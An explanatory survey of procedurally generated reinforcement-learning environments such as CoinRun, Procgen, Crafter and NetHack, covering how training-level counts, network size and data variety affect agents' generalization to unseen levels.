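# Procedurally generated environments as laboratories for studying what agents learn

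## What does procedural generation let a researcher control?

Procedural generation means making game content with an algorithm instead of by hand. A designer writes a program, called a generator, that turns a number into a level, such as a maze, a landscape, or a row of platforms with enemies on them. Different numbers give different levels. Dungeon games have worked this way since the 1980s. In about 2018, machine learning researchers began training game-playing programs, called agents, on some of a generator's levels and then observing what the agents do in levels they have never seen. Because the researcher chooses the training levels, an agent's behavior in the new levels is evidence about what it learned from the old ones.

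### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, usually the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as jumping to the right. The game then advances one step and sometimes gives a reward, a number that the designers attach to events they want. In CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts at the far left of the level and gets a reward only for collecting the coin at the far right. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent dies, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 steps.

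The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given an observation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most experiments discount later rewards a little. In CoinRun, the coin's reward is fixed, but the discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a coin reached after 50 steps counts for about 95 percent of its reward, and one reached after 500 steps for about 61 percent.

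The policy is a neural network. When the observation is an image, it is normally a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image, so a detector for saw blades works wherever the saw appears. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. An inner layer's representation of an observation is the set of numbers it computes from that observation. A feature is a direction or a single unit in the representation that responds to something in particular, such as a coin.

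Most of the agents in this literature have two parts. The actor turns the representation into action probabilities, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more probable in similar situations when it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less probable when it turns out worse. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which plays many copies of the game for a few hundred steps, updates both parts on that experience, then discards it and plays again. PPO also discourages large changes in each update. At the usual setting, once an action's probability has moved by about a fifth of its old value, pushing it further no longer improves the training objective in that round.

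### Why fixed games were not enough

Before suites of procedurally generated environments, the standard test bed was a collection of around 54 Atari games, and researchers trained and scored each agent on the same game. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's post on CoinRun, likened this to testing on the training set in supervised learning, where a program learns from some labeled examples and researchers test it on others.

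Atari games are nearly deterministic, so the same button presses lead to nearly the same screens. An agent can come close to memorizing its action sequences and never has to cope with a new situation, as Hafner (2021) noted in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. An agent that has learned to dodge can therefore get the same score as one that has memorized when to press the button. Some methods openly relied on this near-determinism. Go-Explore, for a time the best approach to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, stored action sequences that led back to places it had already reached, as Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) described in *The NetHack Learning Environment*.

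In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) deliberately recreated the Atari condition by training agents on one fixed sequence of levels in games from Procgen, their own suite. Every episode began at the first level, success led to the next, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the experimenters then put the levels in random order, scores collapsed, and the paper concludes that the agents had "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". An agent can therefore score respectably on a fixed sequence with hardly any skill outside it, though this does not prove that every Atari score came from memory. A researcher who has only the fixed sequence cannot tell whether a score reflects memory or broader skill.

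### From a seed to a level

A generator removes that obstacle because it can always supply a level that the agent has not seen. It builds each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. In the original CoinRun, the generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. In the Procgen version, the seed also determines the type of each section, where the crates are, which obstacles appear and where, and the artwork and background.

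Procgen's rules of motion are also deterministic, so the same seed and the same actions produce the same episode. An agent can therefore still memorize a sequence of actions, but that sequence works on only one seed, and the original CoinRun has 2^32 seeds, about 4.3 billion.

Some features of a level stay the same whatever the seed. In CoinRun, the generator's rules put the coin at the right-hand end of all 4.3 billion levels, so an agent that has learned to run right will do about as well in every level as one that has learned to look for the coin. For this reason, CoinRun later became a standard case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

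The mathematical description of such a game is a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, where those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a hidden parameter that stays constant, the context. They had websites in mind: how a customer reacts to a page depends on age, location or device, which do not change during the visit. In a generated game the context is the level. At the start of each episode the game draws a context c from a distribution P(c), and c stays fixed until the episode ends. It can affect the starting position, the dynamics, the rewards and what the agent sees. The quantity to maximize is the average return over contexts:

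J(π) = E[ R(π, c) ], with c drawn from P(c),

where R(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in level c. In the usual Procgen experiment, P(c) is uniform over a few hundred seeds during training and uniform over all seeds in the test. The agent never receives the seed itself. It has only the picture to go by.

Researchers now use the same formalism outside games. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2026) uses it as the model for a generator whose "levels" are research tasks, such as devising a better loss function. The generator builds each task from a short configuration file.

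### The suites

Procgen, which OpenAI released in December 2019, is a set of 16 arcade-like games, including CoinRun, mazes, space shooters, and a game in which big fish eat small fish. In every game, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel color image and chooses from the same 15 actions. As far as the designers could tell, more than 99 percent of the levels are solvable. Each game has an easy and a hard setting. The designers recommend 200 training levels and 25 million steps for the easy setting, and 500 training levels and 200 million steps for the hard one. Recent papers still use the easy protocol, including *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), where agents train on levels 0 to 199 and are tested on levels from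 200 upward.

Crafter, which Hafner published in 2021, is a single survival game like *Minecraft*, but seen from above. Every episode has a new world of 64 by 64 cells with forests, lakes, caves and mountains. The agent sees an area nine cells wide and seven high, with its inventory drawn underneath. It must eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies while it gathers materials and builds tools. There are 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. Each gives a reward of 1 the first time it occurs in an episode, and changes in health add or subtract a tenth of a point. A researcher can therefore see which abilities an agent has, as well as how much it scored.

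NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon with more than 50 generated floors and escape with it. (The game calls each floor a level, but here a level means the whole dungeon that one seed produces.) The game has over 450 items and 580 types of monster, and an expert's game usually lasts tens of thousands of turns. Küttler and colleagues turned it into a research environment with 93 actions and let researchers control the seeds. They asked researchers to average reported results over 1,000 episodes on seeds not used in training.

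Researchers often use two simpler suites alongside these. MiniGrid consists of small grid worlds with walls, doors, keys, balls, boxes and a goal square. The experimenter can set the size of the rooms in many of them, according to *BabyAI* (2018), which describes a language-learning platform built on MiniGrid. MiniHack uses NetHack's world for smaller tasks. A researcher specifies the parts of a level that matter to the experiment, and the generator fills in the rest.

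### How many levels, which kinds, and how different the test

The number of training levels is the easiest thing to set. Procgen has two options for it, a lowest seed and a count, which together define the training set; a count of zero means no limit. Because the generator stays the same, a researcher can vary how many levels agents see without changing where the levels come from. Experiments have found that agents can need thousands of levels before they stop memorizing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found no experiment on a purely seed-based suite that trained on a single level and tested on all the others, probably because the task is so hard. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) has since come close, training each agent on one MiniGrid level and testing on 1,000 unseen levels. The same study trained 3,000 CoinRun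 agents on 20 levels each.

The mix of levels is harder to control. Seed numbers carry no information about what the levels contain, so level 17 is no more like level 18 than like level 40,000. A researcher who wants more levels with long jumps, or none with enemies, has to generate levels and sort them before choosing seeds. Procgen's difficulty setting gives only coarse control because it shifts the whole distribution of levels. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, show levels from the easy setting that are harder than levels from the hard one. They rewrote the suite to expose more than 200 parameters, including the number of lanes in the road-crossing game Leaper and the agent's speed and jumping ability, which adds about 10 percent to the running time. EnvPool, a software package with its own version of Procgen, has switches that remove the backgrounds or restrict the artwork, so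 an experimenter can hold appearance constant while layouts vary. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that with so many settings in C-Procgen and no agreed protocol, results from different studies become hard to compare.

Finally, the researcher can take the test levels from a different generator, or from different settings of the same one. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) did this in two ways in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter*. They created four visual variants of trees, cows, zombies and other common objects, and in the most extreme condition the agent trained with only the first variant and met the other three in the test. In a separate set of worlds, they kept the objects' appearance but changed how many there were, so an agent might face more zombies or fewer cows than in training.

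### In-distribution tests, out-of-distribution tests and the generalization gap

Tests on unseen levels are in-distribution if the levels come from the training generator at the training settings, and out-of-distribution if they come from another generator or other settings. An in-distribution test shows whether the agent learned something that holds across the generator's output or only the particular levels it practiced on. It can't show what the agent would do if a regularity of the generator broke, such as the coin's place at the end of the level, so a researcher has to test that on levels where the regularity is broken.

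Out-of-distribution tests vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent trains only on Leaper levels that have either few road lanes and few river lanes or many of both. A level with many road lanes and few river lanes combines familiar values in a new way, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A level with more lanes than any in training requires extrapolation, and they argue that there is no reason to expect a standard agent to succeed at it. A researcher can set up either test only if the generator exposes its parameters. With seeds alone, the researcher can vary only the number of levels, so Kirk and colleagues recommend suites that generate the small details procedurally and let the researcher control the important factors.

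The usual measure of the result is the generalization gap, the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

An agent that takes the coin in 95 percent of its training levels and 70 percent of unseen ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. A small gap can also come from poor performance. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly on both sets of levels, and a method can shrink the gap merely by making the agent worse in training. Kirk and colleagues therefore treat the test score as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

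Out-of-distribution test levels may also be harder than the training levels. All 22 achievements remain possible in the altered Crafter worlds, but food is harder to find where cows are scarce, so a lower score there can reflect the difficulty of the world as well as the agent's failure to generalize. An agent trained in a world with few cows would be a fairer baseline.

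## How many levels does an agent need to stop memorising?

The number depends on the game and the network. Most early game experiments needed thousands of levels, some mazes needed tens of thousands, and simple control tasks needed only a handful. Memorising is also a matter of degree, because an agent can memorise its training levels and still learn some skill that works on new ones. Researchers therefore look for the level count at which the generalisation gap closes.

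### CoinRun and the studies around it

For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, which came to about 2 million different levels. Every agent played for 256 million steps, so those with more levels had less practice on each. The experimenters then tested them on unseen levels with no further training, and repeated everything five times with new training sets. They did this with two networks: Nature-CNN, a small one with three convolutional layers that researchers had used for Atari, and the much deeper IMPALA-CNN. The percentages of levels solved were:

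| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve nearly all of their training levels and two thirds of the new ones, a gap of 33 percentage points. IMPALA-CNN's gap falls below 2 points at 4,000 levels and below 1 point at 8,000. Nature-CNN still has a gap of almost 2 points at 16,000 levels, and its gap narrows partly because its training score drops by 10 points over that range.

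The same study included RandomMazes, a maze game in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and needs a network with memory. The gap in this game was still 12 points at 16,000 levels and did not fall to about 1 point until 64,000.

Other groups found the same problem at about the same time. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10 to 10,000 small mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. The best agents reached the maximum training reward however many mazes they trained on, but scores on unseen mazes varied widely, and agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability of one half in each training maze and kept the result fixed for that maze, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual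 mazes. With small training sets, agents still came close to the best possible score. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, they memorised enough to earn some reward.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) first trained agents on levels designed by people. In one of their games, a version of *Zelda*, the player fetches a key and leaves through a door while avoiding enemies. An agent trained on one level scored 7 out of a possible 8 there, but did worse than random play on three of the four other human-designed levels. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth to only 1.9 out of 8. Agents trained on a newly generated level in every episode did better on unseen generated levels, scoring 4.4 out of 6.9 after 100 million steps.

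That skill did not always transfer to levels the generator had not made. In Frogs, a road-crossing game, agents that trained on gradually harder generated levels won 57 percent of the hardest generated test levels and none of the human-made ones. An unlimited supply of levels stops an agent from memorising individual levels, but the agent can still rely on patterns in how the generator builds them.

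At the other extreme, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) found that very few seeds were enough in simple control tasks, where a seed sets the starting position or the goal. About 10 were enough for Acrobot, in which the agent swings a jointed arm, and 5 for Thrower, in which an arm throws a ball into a box. When the task had five boxes in random places and only one gave a reward, agents trained on 100 seeds, 20 times as many as were enough with one box, still overfitted, doing well on those seeds and much worse on others.

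### The Procgen curves

Cobbe and colleagues used Procgen to repeat the CoinRun experiment in 16 games. In each game they built training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels at the hard setting, trained PPO agents with IMPALA networks for 200 million steps on each set, and tested them on held-out levels. They ran each condition four times. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The CoinRun result therefore extends beyond a single platform game, although the number of levels needed varied between games.

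In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, scores rose even on the training levels as the set grew. In supervised learning, training performance normally falls as the set grows, because more examples are harder to fit.

The effect had already appeared in the first study, in a harder variant of CoinRun called CoinRun-Platforms. Coins are scattered across a large level, and the agent earns 1 point for each and 9 more for collecting them all. With 100 levels, agents scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on unseen levels. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 and the test score rose to 8.9. With 409,600 levels, both were about 15.2. A plausible explanation is that the agents could memorise 100 levels, while 1,600 were too many to memorise but too few to force them to learn a general skill.

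Both studies attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels differ in difficulty, and an agent can solve the easy ones early by trial and error. If it learns a general skill there, such as how to time a jump over a gap, it can use that skill on a harder level where random attempts would almost never reach the reward. It then gets some reward on the harder level and can improve there too. An agent that has memorised a separate sequence of actions for each level can't transfer what it learned in this way. Training on more levels makes an agent more likely to learn general skills, which can raise its score even on levels that were in the smaller set.

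An experiment on single hard levels also fits this account. In each of eight Procgen games, the benchmark's designers picked one level on which an agent acting at random would almost never find a reward. They trained PPO on that level alone for 200 million steps, and its average return was zero in all eight games. Variety evidently helps agents find rewards, but a lone hard level is an extreme case because the agent has no easy level to start from. Neither study tested the effect of the curriculum separately, for example by enlarging a training set with levels of equal difficulty.

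### A fixed sequence of levels

In the fixed-sequence experiment, agents looked competent until the levels came in random order. Cobbe and colleagues ran the experiment at Procgen's easy setting to make training feasible. The return was the total reward over all the levels in an episode, so a rising training score meant the agent was getting further along the sequence.

These agents were at the far left of the level-count curve, because an agent that rarely gets past the twentieth level has trained on only about 20 levels. Its training is also very uneven, since it plays the first level in every episode and the twentieth in very few. The experiment does not separate the effect of having few levels from the effect of their fixed order. That would require a control group that played the same 20 levels in random order.

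Atari researchers had tried to counter memorization by adding randomness, such as "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. In maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that neither sticky actions nor random starting positions reliably prevented overfitting, and adding them only during testing did not reliably detect it.

In CoinRun, however, randomness helped a good deal. Cobbe and colleagues found that, with 500 training levels, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved test scores more than any of the standard supervised learning methods they tried, including penalizing large weights and covering parts of the image with colored rectangles. Rewarding the agent for varying its own actions worked about as well. Noise can help an agent generalize, but agents still need to be tested on new levels because a good score under noise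 doesn't show how well they will do there.

### Larger networks

In the Procgen experiments, larger networks memorized less and generalized better, even though they had more room to store individual levels. The designers compared Nature-CNN with three versions of the IMPALA network, which had 1, 2 and 4 times the standard number of channels. (A channel is the output of one pattern detector across the image.) Multiplying the channels by k multiplies the number of parameters by about k², so the largest version had about 16 times as many parameters as the standard one. The designers also divided the learning rate by √k to suit the wider layers.

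The larger networks learned faster on the full distribution of levels and scored better on unseen levels after training on 500 levels, though the benefit varied between games. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. Each result came from three runs.

In the CoinRun table, the deeper network, IMPALA-CNN, generalised better only when its training levels were varied enough. After training on 100 levels, both networks solved 67 percent of unseen levels, but after training on 4,000, IMPALA-CNN was ahead by 17 points. An even larger version, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice the channels, did better still when trained on 500 levels, though further increases in size brought diminishing returns.

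A network's design matters as well as its size. The standard IMPALA network has 15 layers and ends by flattening its feature maps into one long list, which gives the next layer a separate weight for each position on the screen. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) replaced this step with the average of each feature map over all positions. Their network beat larger and more complex ones on Procgen, especially on unseen levels. The gains were greatest in games where the view does not follow the agent, so the same object can appear anywhere on the screen. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that the network generalized better because it was less sensitive to an object's position.

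### The standard protocols

Running the whole curve for every new algorithm would take too much computation, since a single run of 200 million steps took about 24 hours on a graphics processor in the original experiments. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommended two protocols, each with a fixed number of training levels. The hard protocol uses 500 levels, which is near the point where generalization begins to take effect. The easy one uses 200, and a run took only about three hours. They deliberately chose numbers small enough that agents overfit. The protocols therefore measure how much an algorithm learns from a small set of levels, and an algorithm that does poorly on them might do well with 10,000.

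To average across games with different scoring, researchers usually normalize the return R:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is the best possible return or close to it. In easy CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. The blind agent takes the coin in half of the levels, so an agent that takes it in three quarters of them gets a normalized score of 0.5.

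### How far have later algorithms closed the gap?

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2020 that used the 16 Procgen games and four new ones hidden from the contestants. Each agent trained for 8 million steps, on either 200 levels or an unlimited supply, and was tested on 1,000 random levels. The baseline PPO agent had a normalized score of 0.20 with 200 training levels and 0.37 with unlimited levels. The winning team, from the Toyota Research Institute, scored 0.61 and 0.77.

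The restriction to 200 levels thus lowered the winner's score by 0.16 and the baseline's by 0.17. The winner kept a much larger share of its unlimited-level score, 79 percent against the baseline's 54 percent, but most of its improvement over the baseline would have appeared without any limit on levels. The winning method combined random shifts of the image with a variant of PPO that partly separates the training of the actor from that of the critic. The second-placed team scored 0.53 with ordinary PPO, a penalty on large weights and careful tuning. It found no benefit from data augmentation, which had helped in CoinRun.

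On the full easy protocol of 200 levels and 25 million steps, the original PPO agent has a mean test score of 0.33. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports a mean of 0.40 for a 2026 Q-learning method, which estimates the value of each action and takes the best one. The median over games rose only from 0.38 to 0.40, and the largest gains were in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot. The 2020 winner's score of 0.61 is not directly comparable, because it comes from a different set of games and counts the best of three trials.

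Other recent work reports gains over narrower baselines:

- Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised test returns by 52 percent over earlier agents of the same type. These agents represent situations in hyperbolic space, which has room for many branching futures.
- *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) describes policies that learn to ignore irrelevant relations between parts of the observation. They did significantly better on unseen levels after training on 200.
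- *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the 500-level hard protocol and a penalty that pushes the actor toward simpler functions. Final scores improved in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and learning was faster in Jumper.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) also tested agents on held-out levels, in seven Procgen games, but trained them inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game from recorded play. The agents beat those trained by other methods that learn from recordings, so the result is not directly comparable with results from agents trained in the games themselves.

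An agent's test score can rise without closing the gap between training and test performance, because its training score may rise too. A low test score can also reflect poor learning on the training levels rather than a failure to generalize. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight games for 8 million steps. Their mean normalized score was 0.25 on the training levels and 0.19 on unseen ones, so most of the shortfall was already present in training.

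The scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions in the test. The tester can either draw each action at random from the actor's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same trained networks scored 5.9 on unseen levels with random draws and 0.6 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.2. Keshari inspected the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. The eleven that test on held-out levels all draw PPO-type agents' actions at random from the probabilities, but nine of them don't explicitly choose this rule in the code that runs the test. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same rule.

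Agents have had the most trouble generalising in Chaser, Heist and Maze. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* attributes this to rare rewards and the need to plan far ahead. That explanation fits Chaser poorly, since the player gets a small reward for every orb it collects, and it is at best incomplete for Heist. Heist's player must find colored keys in a maze, open the matching locks and take a gem worth 10 points. After 25 million steps, Keshari's agents took the gem in about 69 percent of their 200 training levels, so they had found the rewards there. On unseen levels they took it in 30 percent, compared with 32 percent for random play, so the extra training had taught them nothing measurable about new mazes. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees much less of the maze at a time, agents needed tens of thousands of training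 levels to fully develop that kind of skill.

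## What else changes when the number of levels changes?

An agent that trains on more levels sees more variety, but it also gets less practice on each level unless it trains for longer. The level-count experiments changed both at once, so some of the improvement on unseen levels may have come from the agents having fewer chances to memorize each level.

### Practice per level

In the Procgen experiments, every agent trained for 200 million steps however many levels it had. The average amount of practice was:

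| Training levels | Steps per level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000,000 |
| 500 | 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 |

A CoinRun episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. An agent trained on 500 levels therefore got at least 400 attempts at each, while one trained on 100,000 levels may have had as few as two.

These are only averages. The game picks a level at random for each episode, so all levels get about the same number of attempts, but Tan and colleagues point out that levels with longer episodes supply more of the training data. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) evened this out by giving each of 200 levels its own copy of the game throughout training. Each copy ran for 256 steps in each of about 488 updates, so every level got about 125,000 steps. The main scores come from those same 200 levels, so they don't show whether equal practice helps on new ones.

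The total number of steps is the number of levels times the steps per level, so a researcher can't change one of these three quantities alone. With 500 levels, agents get 400,000 steps per level. Keeping that figure with 100,000 levels would take 40 billion steps, and a single run would last about 200 days at the speed of the original experiments.

This weakens the claim that variety by itself closes the generalization gap. It also means that the 10,000 levels agents needed in some games might be a different number after 50 million steps or 2 billion. In practice, agents with a fixed amount of training still do better on new levels if they spread it over more levels. Training scores in many games also rose as the training set grew, and less repetition can't easily explain why agents played the training levels better after less practice on each.

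Changing the number of steps also makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the standard 500 hard levels but only 50 million steps, to save time. That is 100,000 steps per level, a quarter of the usual amount. Its scores can still be compared with those of its own baselines, which trained for the same number of steps, but not with published scores from 200 million steps.

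### One seed changes many things

Each new seed changes several parts of a level together. In all 16 Procgen games, it determines the artwork and background, and some games have more images to choose from than others. Its other effects depend on the game, according to Cobbe and colleagues' descriptions. In Maze, it sets the walls and the size of the maze, from 3 by 3 cells to 25 by 25, so it also changes the difficulty. In BossFight, it sets the boss's health, the number of rounds and the order of attacks. In BigFish, it sets when and where the other fish appear.

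If an agent trains on 100 mazes and fails in a new one, the unfamiliar background may have confused it, it may have seen too few large mazes, or it may never have learned to search for a route. Training on 10,000 mazes would address all three problems, so a better score would not show which one had caused the failure. Level counts are also hard to compare across games, because BigFish levels vary in different ways than mazes do.

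Kirk and colleagues made this a general argument against test suites that offer only seeds. About 38 percent of the 55 environments in their survey used seed-based generation, some of them alongside settings that a researcher can control. To measure generalization to larger mazes, for example, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or work out how the generator produces them. Making the generator produce a maze of a particular size is often harder still. So a researcher who suspects a specific weakness can't easily test for it, and can't be sure that a test level combines features in a way the agent has never met.

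In Leaper, for example, the generator tends to put more river lanes in levels with more road lanes. Adding seeds gives the agent more examples but doesn't remove this correlation, and a researcher can't ask for a level with many lanes of one kind and few of the other.

Obstacle Tower is one example of the mixed design that Kirk and colleagues recommend. It is a three-dimensional climbing game in which a generator produces the floor layouts and the researcher controls the visual style. Their argument limits what a level-count curve can explain, but it doesn't cast doubt on the curve itself, because agents trained on more seeds do score better on new seeds from the same generator.

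### Setting the factors one at a time

C-Procgen, the version of the suite with more than 200 exposed settings, is the most direct attempt at a remedy. Besides the agent's abilities, a researcher can set how much of the level is visible, how large each reward is, how many sections a level has, and details such as the player's starting size in BigFish. Parallel copies of a game can have different settings, and the researcher can change them between episodes. The software can also report the values used to generate a random level, which would let a researcher sort an agent's failures by cause.

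To find out which kind of variety matters, an experimenter could use C-Procgen to train one group of agents on levels that vary only in length and another on levels that vary only in what the agent can see, with the same number of levels and steps. The 2023 paper that introduced the tool measures running speed and lists possible uses, but doesn't include this experiment. Tan and colleagues admit that so many parameters may be hard to manage.

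The same researchers did use it to study the order in which agents learn. In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (2024), Tan, Wang and Wang found that when agents trained on many levels together, learning shifted gradually from easy settings to hard ones, although nobody had arranged the levels in order. This fits the benchmark designers' explanation for rising training scores, which is that skills from easy levels help agents on hard ones. However, agents would probably master easy levels first even if those levels taught them nothing that helped on the hard ones. A stronger test would be to remove the easy levels and see whether agents still learned the hard ones.

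### Separating variety from amount

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) came closest to separating variety from the amount of training data. In offline learning, an agent learns from recordings of another player and never plays during training, so researchers can choose exactly how many steps to record and how many levels they come from.

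The demonstrator was a PPO agent trained for 25 million steps on easy Procgen levels. The researchers recorded a million of its steps in each game and trained new agents on them with six methods:

- Behavioral cloning learns to predict the action that the demonstrator took.
- BCQ, CQL and IQL are offline reinforcement learning methods. They estimate how good each action is, and each has a safeguard against overrating actions that the recordings don't contain.
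- BCT and the Decision Transformer use a transformer, a network that can take in earlier steps of the episode as well as the current picture. The Decision Transformer also receives a target return.

They used 50 further levels to tune the methods and tested the agents on levels outside both sets. With 200 training levels, behavioral cloning did best on average, although every method did worse than PPO on new levels. Its average scores in six of the games are below, next to the demonstrator's scores and those that Cobbe and colleagues give for an agent that can't see the screen:

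| Game | Demonstrator | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, unseen levels | Agent that can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Miner | 12.5 | 12.4 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Heist | 8.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Maze | 9.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Plunder | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Leaper | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

In one experiment, the researchers kept the total recorded data at a million steps and raised the number of levels from 200 to 400, 800, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Scores on training levels hardly changed, but scores on unseen levels rose for all six methods, so the generalization gap shrank. Meanwhile, the average data per level fell from 5,000 steps to 10. Most Procgen episodes last longer than 10 steps, so the largest set probably covered far fewer than 100,000 levels, but it was still the most varied.

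In another experiment, they kept 200 levels and increased the recordings from 1 million steps to 5 million and then 10 million. Ten times as much data raised training and test scores only slightly, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues had expected something like this, since more samples from the same levels are unlikely to add much variety.

Another check fixed the data per level, at 10 recorded episodes, instead of the total. Going from 200 levels to 1,000 reduced the gap slightly for four of the methods, much as it had when the total was fixed at a million steps. So the benefit of more levels doesn't depend on having less data from each one, at least over that range.

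More levels can help an agent that learns by playing to explore, because they give it easy places to find its first rewards. In the offline experiments, the agent learned from recordings and didn't need to explore, but more training levels still helped it on new levels. Its training scores did not rise, which fits the idea that exploration caused the rise in training scores in ordinary Procgen training. However, the offline agent's scores had little room to rise, because a cloned agent rarely does much better than its demonstrator.

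One weakness of the design is that Mediratta and colleagues trained a new PPO demonstrator for each level count, using that number of levels. A demonstrator trained on 100,000 levels probably relies more on general skill than one trained on 200, and an agent that copies it may pick up some of that skill. Some of the benefit credited to varied recordings may therefore come from a better demonstrator. A cleaner experiment would use one demonstrator, trained on an unlimited supply of levels, and record it on 200 levels for one data set and on 10,000 for another.

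This objection doesn't affect the finding that extra data from the same 200 levels helped very little, because there the levels and the quality of play stayed the same. But that finding depends on having recordings of good play. When the researchers sampled from everything PPO had done during training, including its early failures, all six methods did badly even on the training levels. Increasing those recordings to 10 million steps made little difference, but we can't conclude from this whether variety or amount matters more, because the agents had learned almost nothing.

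### A shopping website and teams of robots

Mediratta and colleagues also used WebShop, a simulated shopping site with more than a million products. The agent reads a description of an item and must find it, choose the right options and buy it. Each new instruction serves as a new level.

They trained behavioral cloning, CQL and BCQ on between 100 and 10,000 recorded shopping sessions. Scores on both training and new instructions rose sharply at about 500 sessions and changed little after that, though the share of perfect purchases kept rising slightly for BCQ and CQL. In these data sets, more sessions also meant more instructions, so the improvement could come from either the amount of data or its variety. Only the study's Procgen experiments support the claim that variety matters more than amount.

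*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent support. Teams of agents were trained on recordings from four cooperative environments, including a robot warehouse where each task has its own floor plan and number of robots. Average scores on new tasks were 3.2 times as high when teams trained on the full set of 5 to 10 tasks as when they trained on one. The increase ranged from 1.3 times in a foraging game to 5.4 times in the warehouse.

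Each extra task came with its own recordings, so adding tasks also added data. To separate the two effects, the researchers added recordings in the warehouse without adding tasks. Scores on the training tasks improved, but scores on new tasks leveled off. This agrees with the Procgen result in a very different setting. However, the check covered only one of the four environments, and each result came from three runs.

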